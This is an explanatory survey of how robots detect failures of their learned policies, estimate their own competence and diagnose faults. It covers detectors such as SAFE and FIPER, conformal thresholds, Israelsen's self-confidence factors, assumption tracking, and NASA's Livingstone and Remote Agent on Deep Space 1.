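Many robots now use learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images into movements. A vision-language-action model is a large policy that also takes an instruction in ordinary words. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models complete 80 to 90 per cent of their attempts at tasks from their training but only 30 to 60 per cent at new tasks. No engineer has written down what each internal step should achieve, so researchers build failure detectors from recordings of the policy's attempts, called runs.

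SAFE, the detector that Gu and colleagues built, reads the numbers in the policy's last internal layer. A small network turns them into a failure score at each step, and SAFE raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The researchers trained this network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. They chose this signal because they found that the internal states of failing runs often resemble each other, even across different tasks.

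Gu and colleagues measured how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones using ROC-AUC, the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50. On unseen tasks in simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged 77 and 78, and the best competing method reached 74. Uncertainty measures borrowed from research on language models averaged between 54 and 71. On a real robot arm with 13 more varied tasks, no method exceeded 64 on the unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because failures in such different tasks have less in common.

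In one of the simulators, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failed run continues until time runs out. A program that merely counted the seconds would have seemed to detect failures perfectly. To avoid this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same point in time.

SAFE needs examples of failure, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that needs only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. It raises an alarm only if two warnings occur together. The first comes from random network distillation and occurs when recent camera images look unfamiliar to the policy. The second occurs when the policy's proposed movements are too uncertain.

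To measure that uncertainty, the software samples many proposals from the policy for the same image and calculates their entropy. Entropy is low when the proposals fall into a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. If 16 proposals lead round an obstacle, 8 on the left and 8 on the right, the policy has two clear options and the entropy is 1 bit. If all 16 end in different places, the entropy is 4 bits. Variance could be larger in the harmless two-option case, because left and right are far apart.

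Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, and altered some of the objects and starting positions. FIPER flagged 91 per cent of failed runs, on average 30 per cent of the way through the allotted time. It also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. When either warning alone could set off the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

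### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE and FIPER both use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from a sample of earlier scores. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a simple version for a two-armed robot. The researchers collect normal runs, smooth the scores within each run, and keep the highest score from each. They set a threshold that few of these highest scores exceed.

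Suppose there are 50 successful runs and the designers accept false alarms in at most 10 per cent of future successful runs. They take the highest score from each run and sort these scores from low to high. They then multiply the number of runs plus one by the share that should pass without an alarm, which gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, and round up, so the threshold is the 46th score. A new successful run is equally likely to rank in any of 51 places among these scores. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. The calculation works however the scores are distributed.

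With *n* runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). FIPER had ten runs for each real task, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 9.1 per cent. Failure scores also tend to change during a run, so Gu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a margin wide enough that a new successful run's score will stay below the threshold throughout the run with the chosen probability.

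The guarantee requires that the new run be equally likely to take any of the 51 places. This follows if the scores are exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. In practice, the new run must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky set of 50 runs can give a threshold that causes more false alarms.

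Conditions rarely stay the same for long. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* says the guarantee does not strictly hold in use because hardware wears, sensors drift, and the surroundings or the operators' behaviour change. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that it may not hold when successive measurements depend on each other. The machine's own adjustments can also break the guarantee, because changing its behaviour in response to its scores changes its future scores.

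The researchers who tested SAFE calibrated the threshold on one set of tasks and applied it to others. On three of five benchmarks, successful runs triggered false alarms more often than the nominal rate allowed. Statisticians can correct for a known change by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. They must know how much more or less likely each kind of run has become, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this requirement as the practical obstacle when the data are as complex as images. The correction is hardest for unanticipated situations, because nobody can calculate their probability beforehand.

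The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their best results came from a type of threshold without the guarantee. With a threshold that has the guarantee, FIPER flagged 16 per cent of successful runs instead of 35, but it caught only 72 per cent of failures and took about 50 per cent longer to catch them.

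### Detectors that followed in 2026

Several newer detectors address weaknesses of SAFE. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise how it learns from failed runs. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats the successful grasp as part of the failure. Their method requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores be higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it. The network thus learns roughly when the failure began without anyone marking the moment. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, was up to 11.7 per cent better than that of the strongest comparable detector.

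SAFE also needs access to the policy's internals, which a manufacturer may not provide. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the movement commands that the policy sends to the robot, and reports a 9 per cent lead in ROC-AUC for early detection on unseen tasks.

Changed surroundings remain a serious problem. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real robot with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With one of two policies, SAFE averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Adding deliberately disturbed runs to the training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54, which is still lower than always predicting failure. With the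 other policy, the detector given disturbed runs scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SAFE and 0.77 for always predicting failure. Disturbed training data help, but only with the kinds of disturbance included in the data or similar ones.

All these detectors judge a run by currently available signals. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what a proposed movement will lead to. One network learns to recognise failure in camera images. Another takes the current image and the next few proposed movements and predicts how the first network would represent the resulting scene. An alarm goes off if either the current or the predicted scene looks too much like a failure. Giving the predictor movements from a different run of the same task lowered its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67, so it does use the proposed movements.

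Liu and colleagues tested their detector and several earlier ones on the same recordings of a real robot. The table shows the balanced accuracy for each task, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and the time each check adds to the policy's computation.

| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 158 ms |
| SAFE | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 | almost none |
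| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 ms for the prediction, 10 ms for the current image |

The detectors do not rank in the same order on all three tasks. On a measure that also rewards early alarms, SAFE did slightly better than ReAP on the cloth-folding task. FIPER did worse here than in its own tests, but Römer and colleagues designed it for policies that perform one task, and it does not learn from failures. The robot carried on regardless of the alarms, so the comparison measures how well the detectors recognise trouble, not how many failures a robot would have avoided by acting on the alarms.

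### How many alarms are real?

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a machine checks itself at regular intervals, and one interval in 10,000 is abnormal. The detector catches 99 per cent of abnormal intervals and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones. Out of a million intervals, 100 are abnormal, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are normal, and it flags 9,999 of those. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are real.

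Greater sensitivity would barely change this. Even if the detector caught every abnormal interval, only 100 of its 10,099 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one normal interval in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

A second detector can do this if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have the same error rates and the machine reacts only when both raise an alarm, they wrongly flag about 100 of the million intervals and correctly flag 98. FIPER applies the same logic by requiring two warnings. The gain shrinks when both detectors make the same mistakes, which might happen if a strange but harmless object makes both the image unfamiliar and the movements uncertain.

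The published figures for learned policies come from tests in which failure is common. The policies that Liu and colleagues monitored on the real robot failed in 25 to 50 per cent of runs, and Gu and colleagues left out one simulated task because the robot succeeded 98 per cent of the time. FIPER raises an alarm in 91 per cent of failed runs and 35 per cent of successful ones, so if half of all runs fail, 72 per cent of its alarms are real. If the same rates held for a robot that fails once in a hundred runs, fewer than 3 per cent of the alarms would be real.

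## How does a machine judge whether it can do its task?

To judge whether the machine can still finish its task, the software needs an estimate of how the task will turn out and a standard for an acceptable result. An alarm alone, even a correct one, is not enough to make this judgment.

The standard for judging whether a machine can do its task comes from outside its software. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls this a competency standard, which a user, a company or a professional body may set. A truck that needs 25 minutes for a delivery is competent if the standard is 30 minutes, but not if it is 20.

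The software can get the estimate in at least two ways. It can simulate the task many times with its own model and compare the results with the standard. Or it can check whether the assumptions behind its programs hold and look up how earlier attempts went under similar conditions.

### Five factors for a doughnut truck

Israelsen and colleagues developed the simulation approach, which they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, mainly for agents that plan with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts in a town where a motorcycle gang will steal the load if it catches the truck. Sensors on the ground help the software estimate where the gang is. Before each delivery, a human supervisor who has no detailed knowledge of the software must approve or cancel the trip.

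The method divides the truck's confidence into five factors:

- Alignment with user intent is how well the software's description of the task, including the rewards, matches what the user wants.
- Model and data validity is how well the model's predictions match what happens in reality.
- Solver quality is how good the truck's policy is compared with one from a planning program that the designers trust.
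- Outcome assessment is how the likely results of following the policy compare with the standard.
- Historical performance is what earlier attempts at this task or similar ones, by this truck or others, suggest about the next.

Separate factors are useful because a poor prospect can have different causes. If the only road to the customer runs past the gang, the outcome assessment will be low even with a perfect policy, and the supervisor should cancel the trip. If the onboard computer had too little time to find a good policy, solver quality will be low, and more calculation time may be enough to fix the problem. In an earlier scheme by Hutchins and colleagues, people had to set the confidence ratings by hand for each new situation. Israelsen and colleagues want the software to calculate them, and have worked out detailed methods for outcome assessment and solver quality.

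### Scoring the likely outcomes

An agent of this kind already calculates the average reward it can expect, but two tasks with the same average can carry very different risks. Israelsen and colleagues therefore simulate the policy many times and use the whole distribution of results. They write *z* for the outcome of a run, such as its total reward, *f*(*z*) for the probability density of the outcomes, and *z*∗ for the lowest acceptable outcome. They then calculate two quantities, the upper and lower partial moments:

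UPM = ∫ (*z* − *z*∗) *f*(*z*) d*z*, taken over all outcomes above *z*∗

LPM = ∫ (*z*∗ − *z*) *f*(*z*) d*z*, taken over all outcomes below *z*∗

The UPM multiplies each surplus over the standard by its probability and adds up the results. The LPM does the same for each shortfall. The outcome-assessment score combines them:

*I* = 2 / (1 + e^(−*k* log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM^*k* − LPM^*k*) / (UPM^*k* + LPM^*k*)

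The positive number *k* determines how steeply the score changes around zero. The score is 1 if no simulated run falls short of the standard, −1 if every run does, and 0 if surpluses and shortfalls balance. Financial analysts use similar ratios to judge investments. Such ratios suit reports to people because people also tend to judge risky prospects by gains and losses relative to a reference point.

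The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road and 1,000 if it is captured, and it gains 1,000 for arriving. To meet a standard of zero points, it must arrive within ten steps without meeting the gang. Suppose a supervisor is comparing deliveries in two towns. In the quiet town, the truck arrives after six steps in 90 per cent of simulated runs and scores 400 points. In the other 10 per cent, it takes eleven steps and scores −100. In the dangerous town, it arrives after two steps in 75 per cent of runs and scores 800, but in the other 25 per cent the gang catches it immediately and it scores −1,000. The average is 350 points in both towns.

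For the quiet town, the UPM is 0.9 × 400 = 360 and the LPM is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With *k* = 1, the score is 350/370, or 0.95. For the dangerous town, the UPM is 600 and the LPM is 250, so the score is 350/850, or 0.41. The numerator is the same because UPM minus LPM always equals the average outcome minus the standard. The denominator is the average distance from the standard, in either direction. A task with an acceptable average therefore scores lower when its good and bad results are widely scattered.

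Two towns can have the same score but different probabilities of success. In a third, congested town, the truck might score 400 points in three runs out of eight and −100 in the other five, because it arrives one step late. The UPM is then 150 and the LPM 62.5, which again gives 0.41. The truck never loses its doughnuts in this town, but it misses the standard in 62.5 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent in the dangerous town.

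Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest several remedies. One is to square the distances from the standard, which gives large losses more weight. The dangerous town then scores 0.32 and the congested one 0.81, but squared quantities are harder to explain to a supervisor. Another remedy is to report a separate score for each outcome, such as lateness or capture. If only success or failure matters, the software can ignore the distances and use the ratio of the two probabilities.

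A score can also be low because the task is too hard for any policy. In one typical problem, the researchers simulated 10,000 deliveries with the best possible policy for the truck's model. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than it reached its destination, and the score was negative. In another test, they varied the road network but kept the rewards and the standard the same. The score indicated certain failure when every route led to capture, and rose to high confidence when the truck had several ways to escape.

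### Comparing the policy with a better one

For large problems, a truck's computer can't find the best policy in the time available. It may instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves from the current position up to a certain depth. To measure how much this shortcut worsens the policy, Israelsen and colleagues compare it with that of a "trusted solver", a planning program that uses more time, processing power or memory than the truck has.

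The truck cannot run the trusted solver on each new task, so the designers run it in advance on a sample of tasks. They then train a surrogate model to predict, from a task's features, what rewards the trusted solver's policy would earn. In the doughnut example, the surrogate consisted of two neural networks, one for the average reward and one for its uncertainty, trained on 341 randomly generated road networks. When the truck gets a new task, it simulates its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

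The comparison depends on which policy has the higher average reward, how much the two distributions of rewards overlap, and how large the difference is relative to the range of rewards across many tasks. The last factor matters because if one policy reliably earns 1 point and the other reliably earns 2, the distributions hardly overlap, but the difference means little when rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000. The resulting score is between 0 and 2, where 1 means the truck's policy is as good as the trusted solver's and lower values mean it is worse.

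The researchers tried the score on networks with 13 and 45 intersections, this time simulating the trusted solver directly instead of using the surrogate. On the small network, where the trusted solver searched to depth 9, searches to depths 1 and 2 scored 0.41 and 0.42, depth 3 scored 0.78, and depths of 6 or more scored about 1. On the large network, where the trusted solver searched to depth 25, a search to depth 10 scored only 0.43, although that depth was ample for the small network.

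Searching deeper did not always produce a better policy. On the large network, a search depth of 1 scored 0.83 and a depth of 7 only 0.37, so ranking these two policies by the amount of computation behind them would have put the worse one first. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a truck with a little foresight waits to avoid the gang and loses points for the delay, while a truck with almost none keeps driving.

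The score has two weak points. It describes each distribution of rewards only by its average and spread, although deliveries tend to end either well or very badly. The researchers admit that this simplification is sometimes a stretch. The score is also relative to a trusted solver, so a truck with a poor policy can match the solver if the solver is poor too.

### Models, intentions and experience

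Outcome assessment depends on solver quality. Israelsen and colleagues took the easy road network, where the truck's confidence had been high, and stopped the planning program before it had found a good policy. Every simulated delivery then ended with a negative total, and the outcome score fell to −1. The prediction was correct for that policy, but a supervisor who saw only this score might have concluded that the town was too dangerous. The outcome and solver quality scores therefore have to appear together.

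Both scores also depend on the model, and running more simulations cannot reveal anything the model leaves out, such as the lunar rover's dragging brake. The factor for model validity is meant to catch such errors, but it is one of the three that the researchers have not fully worked out. They propose using standard statistical tests to compare records of real trips with the model's predictions. A truck cannot do this before its first delivery in a new town, because it has no records of trips there. For some models, such as large neural networks, suitable tests do not yet exist.

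Alignment with user intent is even harder to assess. The software would have to check that its rewards rank results as the user would, and that its states and actions cover everything the user cares about. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for the second check. They describe what the historical performance factor should do but give no formula for it. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up chases early or wait in ambush. If another company's trucks discover this first, their experience should change the confidence of a truck whose model does not include it.

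The two finished scores are meant for use before a task, but the truck can also recalculate them on the way if it observes something very unlikely under its model, such as the gang appearing in an unexpected place.

After a series of tasks, the designers can check the predictions against the results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a truck predicts success with probability 0.8 before every trip and succeeds in eight out of ten, its Brier score is 0.16. If it succeeds in only five out of ten, the score rises to 0.34. A lower score means the predictions were more accurate. It doesn't measure how well the truck does its task, so a truck that always fails and always predicts success with probability 0 gets a perfect score of 0.

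### Listing what the programs take for granted

Cao, Gautam and colleagues observe in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* that every decision-making program works well only under certain conditions. If these conditions hold, a robot should perform as its designers expect, so in their method the robot monitors the conditions to predict its own performance. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, tested a first version of this method on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to its charger.

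The designers first list the assumptions that each of the robot's programs makes. The maze robot has three programs. The first makes a map from an overhead camera's pictures. It assumes, among other things, that the pictures are recent and have little noise, that the robot is blue and the charger red, and that nothing else has those colours. The second plans a path and assumes that the obstacles stay where they are and that it can find a path within 1,500 search steps. The third drives the wheels and assumes that they respond to commands, turn at the expected speed and move the robot in a straight line.

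Designers also list what should be true of each program's output. For example, successive maps should agree, and the robot should approach the charger at the expected rate.

They then write an alignment checker for nearly every assumption, a small program that repeatedly tests whether the assumption holds. Some assumptions are hard to test, and the researchers wrote no checker for whether the camera was in its proper place. Because single readings can be wrong, an assumption's new value is 30 per cent of its old value plus 70 per cent of the latest reading. An assumption that has held for a long time has a value of 1. One violation lowers it to 0.3 and a second to 0.09, but after a single false reading it recovers to 0.79 at the next step.

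Progress checkers supplement these tests by measuring how the task is going, for instance by the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. They respond to anything that slows the robot down, including problems the designers did not anticipate.

### From broken assumptions to a prediction

The checkers produce a list of numbers for each moment of a run. To turn these into a prediction, the robot needs examples from training runs. At each moment of a training run, the planning program estimated how much longer the robot would need if all assumptions held. For the maze robot, this estimate was 1.2 times the path length divided by top speed, plus four seconds per straight segment to allow for turning. After the run, the researchers divided the time the robot had actually taken from that moment by the estimate. If the robot had an estimated 100 seconds left but took 150,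 the factor for that moment was 1.5.

During a new run, the software searches the training data for the moments whose checker values were most similar to the current ones. Statisticians call this the nearest-neighbour method. Each neighbour's factor gives one prediction of the finishing time, and closer neighbours get more weight. Suppose that a robot has been driving for 40 seconds, has an estimated 100 seconds to go and must finish within 220. Five neighbours have these factors and weights:

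| Factor | Weight | Predicted finishing time | Within 220 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 140 s | Yes |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 150 s | Yes |
| 1.3 | 0.20 | 170 s | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 190 s | Yes |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 260 s | No |

The weights of the neighbours that predict success add up to 0.9, which is the estimated probability that the robot will finish in time. Designers can choose a threshold, such as 0.7, below which the robot reports a predicted failure. The software can make a first prediction before the robot moves, because it can already check the camera and the map. It updates the prediction throughout the run.

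Cao and colleagues contrast their method with the one in *Can you do this?*, which requires knowing in advance how likely each elementary action is to succeed. Cao's method instead uses training runs, some of which must fail.

### Tests in mazes and on a tabletop

In the navigation study, the researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. They added noise or distortion to the camera images and changed the wheel speed or made the robot drift to one side. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more assumption violations per unit of time. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 across the mazes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is a favourable test, because the checkers included ones for all four kinds of disturbance.

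Gautam and colleagues trained the predictor on two of the mazes and tested it on the other two. They compared it with a baseline that used only the robot's speed and progress so far. Early in a run, the alignment checkers distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail much better than the baseline did. The baseline caught up once the robot had driven far enough for its progress to be informative. A combination of the two did best overall.

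Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in a second kind of maze, made of square cells. The robot planned its route for an assumed maze that could differ from the real one, for example in its walls, its rewards or the chance that a move would go wrong. In the training runs, the assumed maze was correct or differed in one respect, while in the test runs it differed in two. By halfway through the allotted time, the predictor could distinguish successes from failures well. It needed longer than in the first study because the robot could sense only the cells next to it and had to move to discover most differences. The result is limited but direct evidence that such a method can handle new combinations of familiar problems.

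The third study used a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. The study included 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera's settings in 20 of each. Again, the alignment checkers detected coming failures much earlier than the progress checkers.

Cao and colleagues also changed conditions in the middle of a run, which exposed weaknesses of both kinds of checker:

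- When the maze robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, the prediction based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The one based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then.
- When damage made the robot drift so badly that it drove in circles, the alignment checkers detected the violations, but the software still predicted success. The drift was about twice as strong as any in the training runs, so the nearest neighbours were runs with a milder problem.
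- When new walls appeared in the cell maze, a checker noticed them one step later, but the prediction recovered after two more steps because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. It then began to hit a wall repeatedly. No alignment checker covered collisions, so only the progress checker that counted them reacted quickly.
- When a person kept moving each block just before the arm could grasp it, the checker for a stationary world malfunctioned. The alignment checkers alone predicted success, while the progress checkers recognised within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was failing.

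These are single runs, so they show how the method can fail but not how often it does. The runaway drift is the most serious case for unanticipated situations. The robot had the right checker, and it worked, but the robot had no experience to help it interpret the violation. Cao and colleagues suggest that future versions should also consider whether current conditions fall within the range of the training data. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, such as random network distillation, could do this.

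### Does a list of assumptions bring back the old problem?

Designers cannot list every failure, and Israelsen and colleagues question whether they can list every assumption either. They argue that a sophisticated agent may rest on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing than the original task. Designers also do not know beforehand which assumptions will matter. Nor does a violated assumption always lead to failure, since the truck could still succeed if its sensors broke down on the same day as the gang's motorcycles.

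Self-assessment takes a lot of code even for a simple robot. Cao and colleagues needed about 1,100 lines to make the maze robot map, plan and drive, and more than 2,700 to make it assess itself. They accept that identifying all assumptions can be difficult or even infeasible.

A progress checker, one of the main methods, measures whether a robot is getting closer to its goal. A robot that isn't getting closer has a problem, whatever the cause, so the checker can detect problems whose causes the designer didn't foresee. The drawback is that a lack of progress takes time to show.

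Their second answer is that a partial list may be enough. Violations tend to occur together, because a noisy image also spoils the map and makes the wheels appear faulty. From the start of the run, every subset of checkers the researchers tried did substantially better than guessing, and after a tenth of the run all of them did well. The sensor checkers alone gave good predictions for relatively little effort. Cao and colleagues do not expect the same subset to be best for other robots. To reduce the work, they propose that the makers of widely used robot software publish its assumptions and the checkers for them.

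Another reason a list of assumptions can be much shorter than a list of failures is that many causes can violate the same assumption. A dragging brake, a flat tyre, a side wind and causes nobody has thought of can all violate the assumption that the robot drives straight. Violations can still combine in many ways, but the designers do not write a response for each combination because the software estimates the result from similar cases. They still have to anticipate violations to some extent, since the training runs must include ones of roughly the right kind and severity.

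Assumption tracking has an advantage over simulation when the model is incomplete, because a checker can respond to causes that nobody modelled. If the model is sound and the task is new, simulation has the advantage because it doesn't need earlier attempts at similar tasks.

### Learning from people's corrections

A machine can also learn its limits from the people who supervise it. Basich and colleagues developed competence-aware systems that do this, and Svegliato and colleagues built related ones. Israelsen and colleagues explain that these systems add information about normal and abnormal operating conditions to their description of the state. The systems learn from experience and human feedback which level of autonomy and how much human involvement suit each situation.

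As a simplified example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a road on its own or wait one minute for a person's approval. If it crosses on its own and a person has to stop it, it loses five minutes. At quiet crossings, people have stopped it in 2 of 20 attempts, so it loses an average of half a minute by crossing on its own and should go ahead. At busy crossings, people have stopped it in 6 of 20 attempts, so it loses an average of a minute and a half and should ask first.

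The robot does not need to know why people stopped it, so it can learn about dangers that its designers left out of the model. But it can only learn to distinguish situations that its states represent differently. If all six interventions happened when the low sun dazzled the camera, and the robot does not record the sun's position, it will ask at every busy crossing, even those it could manage well. It also needs some attempts in each kind of situation, and the people who correct it have to be right.

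Israelsen and colleagues see purpose as the main difference between competence-aware systems and their own method. Competence-aware systems are designed to improve an agent's performance at a particular task, and they do not produce a report that a person could use to judge the agent's prospects across a range of tasks.

### Do people decide better with a report?

Such reports are useful only if they help people make better decisions. In an experiment by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 participants recruited online acted as supervisors of the doughnut truck. They saw randomly generated maps showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and approved or cancelled each delivery. Some also received the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality or both, translated into words. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, paid a small penalty for each one they cancelled and lost much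 more if the gang caught the truck.

Those who received both scores did significantly better than the other groups and completed more deliveries on average. They also reported slightly more trust in the software. Israelsen and colleagues consider it a good sign that trust rose only slightly. The task was difficult and the truck often failed, so a large rise would have suggested that the reports impressed people more than they should have.

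People might also decide better because any report makes them think harder. A later study tested this by giving some participants randomly generated reports, and another used a real robot whose failures had visible physical consequences. Both had results similar to the original study's. All of the studies come from the research programme that developed the method, and they involve navigation and search tasks in which a person makes a simple choice about one robot.

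## How does a machine diagnose a fault and reconfigure itself?

When a machine detects that its task is at risk, its software has to diagnose which component has failed and then find a configuration of the remaining components that still does the job. Williams and Nayak built Livingstone to do both with one model of the hardware and one search method.

### A model made of modes

For each component, Livingstone's model lists a few modes, some working and some failed, with a few logical rules for each mode. A valve driver, for example, is the electronic unit that passes commands to a valve. It passes on a command to open when it is "on" and passes nothing when it is "off". It can also fail, either permanently or in a way that a reset command will fix. At every step, each component either makes its normal transition, the change that the latest command should cause, or moves into a failed mode.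 Each transition has a probability.

The rules use coarse terms such as "flow" and "no flow" instead of litres per second. Williams and Nayak argue that such models are adequate for many hardware faults and give fewer false diagnoses, because small errors in the engineers' numbers do not affect them. But coarse models provide less detail. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that a coarse model can identify a failed thruster from the direction in which a spacecraft turns, but cannot predict how well the craft will fly without it. A model that only distinguished "normal" from "hot" could not have predicted how long the lunar rover's motor needs to cool.

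### Two valves and a sensor

Suppose fuel can reach an engine through either of two parallel pipes. Valve A controls one pipe and valve B the other, and a sensor where the pipes meet reports "flow" or "no flow". Each valve works with probability 0.97, is stuck closed with probability 0.02 and is stuck open with probability 0.01. The sensor works with probability 0.99 and is otherwise dead, in which case it always reports "no flow". The three components have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of modes. Both valves start closed. The software commands valve A to open, and the sensor still reports "no flow".

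By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination, given the reading, is proportional to

P(reading | combination) × P(combination).

In this example, the first factor is 1 if the combination predicts the actual reading and 0 if it predicts the other one. Livingstone can therefore test the combinations in order of their prior probability and keep those that fit. (In larger models, a combination may predict no particular reading. The first factor then lies between 0 and 1, and Williams and Nayak say that estimating it needs more research.) The search begins like this:

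| Combination | Prior probability | Predicted reading | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.9315 | Flow | No |
| Only A has failed, stuck closed | 0.0192 | No flow | Yes |
| Only A has failed, stuck open | 0.0096 | Flow | No |
| Only the sensor has failed | 0.0094 | No flow | Yes |

The search is short because each contradiction rules out several combinations. The software needed only two assumptions to predict "flow" in the first test, that valve A works and that the sensor works. Valve B was irrelevant, because fuel coming through A is enough to produce the reading. The two assumptions form a conflict, which means they cannot both be true. Livingstone therefore discards all three combinations that contain both at once, and afterwards considers only candidates in which A or the sensor has failed. It never tests whether B alone is stuck closed, although that was as likely beforehand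 as A being stuck closed. The third test reveals another conflict, between "A is stuck open" and "the sensor works", which excludes three more combinations.

After four tests, Livingstone's two leading diagnoses are that the only fault is valve A stuck closed (65 per cent probability) and that the only fault is a dead sensor (32 per cent). The remaining 3 per cent covers combinations of faults.

Conflicts save far more work in large systems. Williams and Nayak tested the diagnostic search on ten standard electronic circuits, using 20 random single faults in each. The largest circuit had 3,512 components with four modes each, giving about 10²¹¹⁴ combinations, yet Livingstone checked only 71 and took about a minute. It never checked more than 140 in any circuit. Single faults suit this search because it begins with the most likely combinations. The program also stopped after ten diagnoses,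 or as soon as the next one was 100 times less likely than the best.

Stopping the search early can cause Livingstone to miss the true explanation during a long mission. At each step, the program extends only the explanations it has kept. If it dropped the true one because its initial probability was too low, it cannot recover that explanation from later readings.

### The cheapest repair that works either way

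To find a repair, Livingstone runs the same kind of search over commands instead of faults. It looks for the optimal command that will achieve the goal in the next state, whichever of the remaining diagnoses is true.

Suppose valve B can open only once, like some of the valves on Cassini. The designers therefore assign a penalty of 10 to opening B, 1 to repeating the command to valve A, and 0 to doing nothing. If the sensor is dead, fuel is already flowing and the machine need not act. If A is stuck closed, neither waiting nor repeating the command will help. Opening B is the only action that gets fuel to the engine under both diagnoses, so Livingstone opens B.

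The next reading helps to settle the diagnosis. If the sensor now reports "flow", it works, and valve A was stuck. If it still reports "no flow", the sensor is dead with a probability of about 96 per cent, because the alternative is that both valves are stuck closed. (This leaves out the small chance of a new fault in the meantime.)

If the sensor was dead all along, the machine has used up its spare valve unnecessarily. A program that planned further ahead might first check whether fuel was leaving the tank. If that test cost 2 and always gave the right answer, the average cost would fall from 10 to about 8.7. The 1996 version of Livingstone could not choose to test first because it considered only the current state and the next one. Williams and Nayak accepted that limit to make the program fast.

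### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

NASA tested Livingstone in space in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out twelve new technologies. Livingstone was one of three main parts of a program called Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive broke the schedule down into commands, and Livingstone checked the effects of those commands and proposed repairs. Operators on the ground could specify goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of sending a list of timed commands.

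Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, a set of power switches and some of the navigation and attitude control (keeping the craft pointed in the right direction). The ordinary flight software did the rest. Bernard and colleagues report that the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a schedule. The spacecraft's processor ran at 20 MHz, and Remote Agent could use at most 45 per cent of its capacity.

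The software responded to faults at two levels. If a device did not behave as predicted, the executive requested a repair from Livingstone while the current task continued. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the schedule, put the craft into a standby state and requested a new schedule from the planner that accounted for the damage.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes four simulated failures:

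- The camera seemed to be stuck in the "on" position. When repeated attempts to switch it off failed, the planner made a new schedule that allowed for the power the camera would keep using.
- An electronics unit seemed to have failed, and Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it.
- A sensor gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly blamed the sensor instead of the device it was measuring.
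- A thruster seemed to be stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

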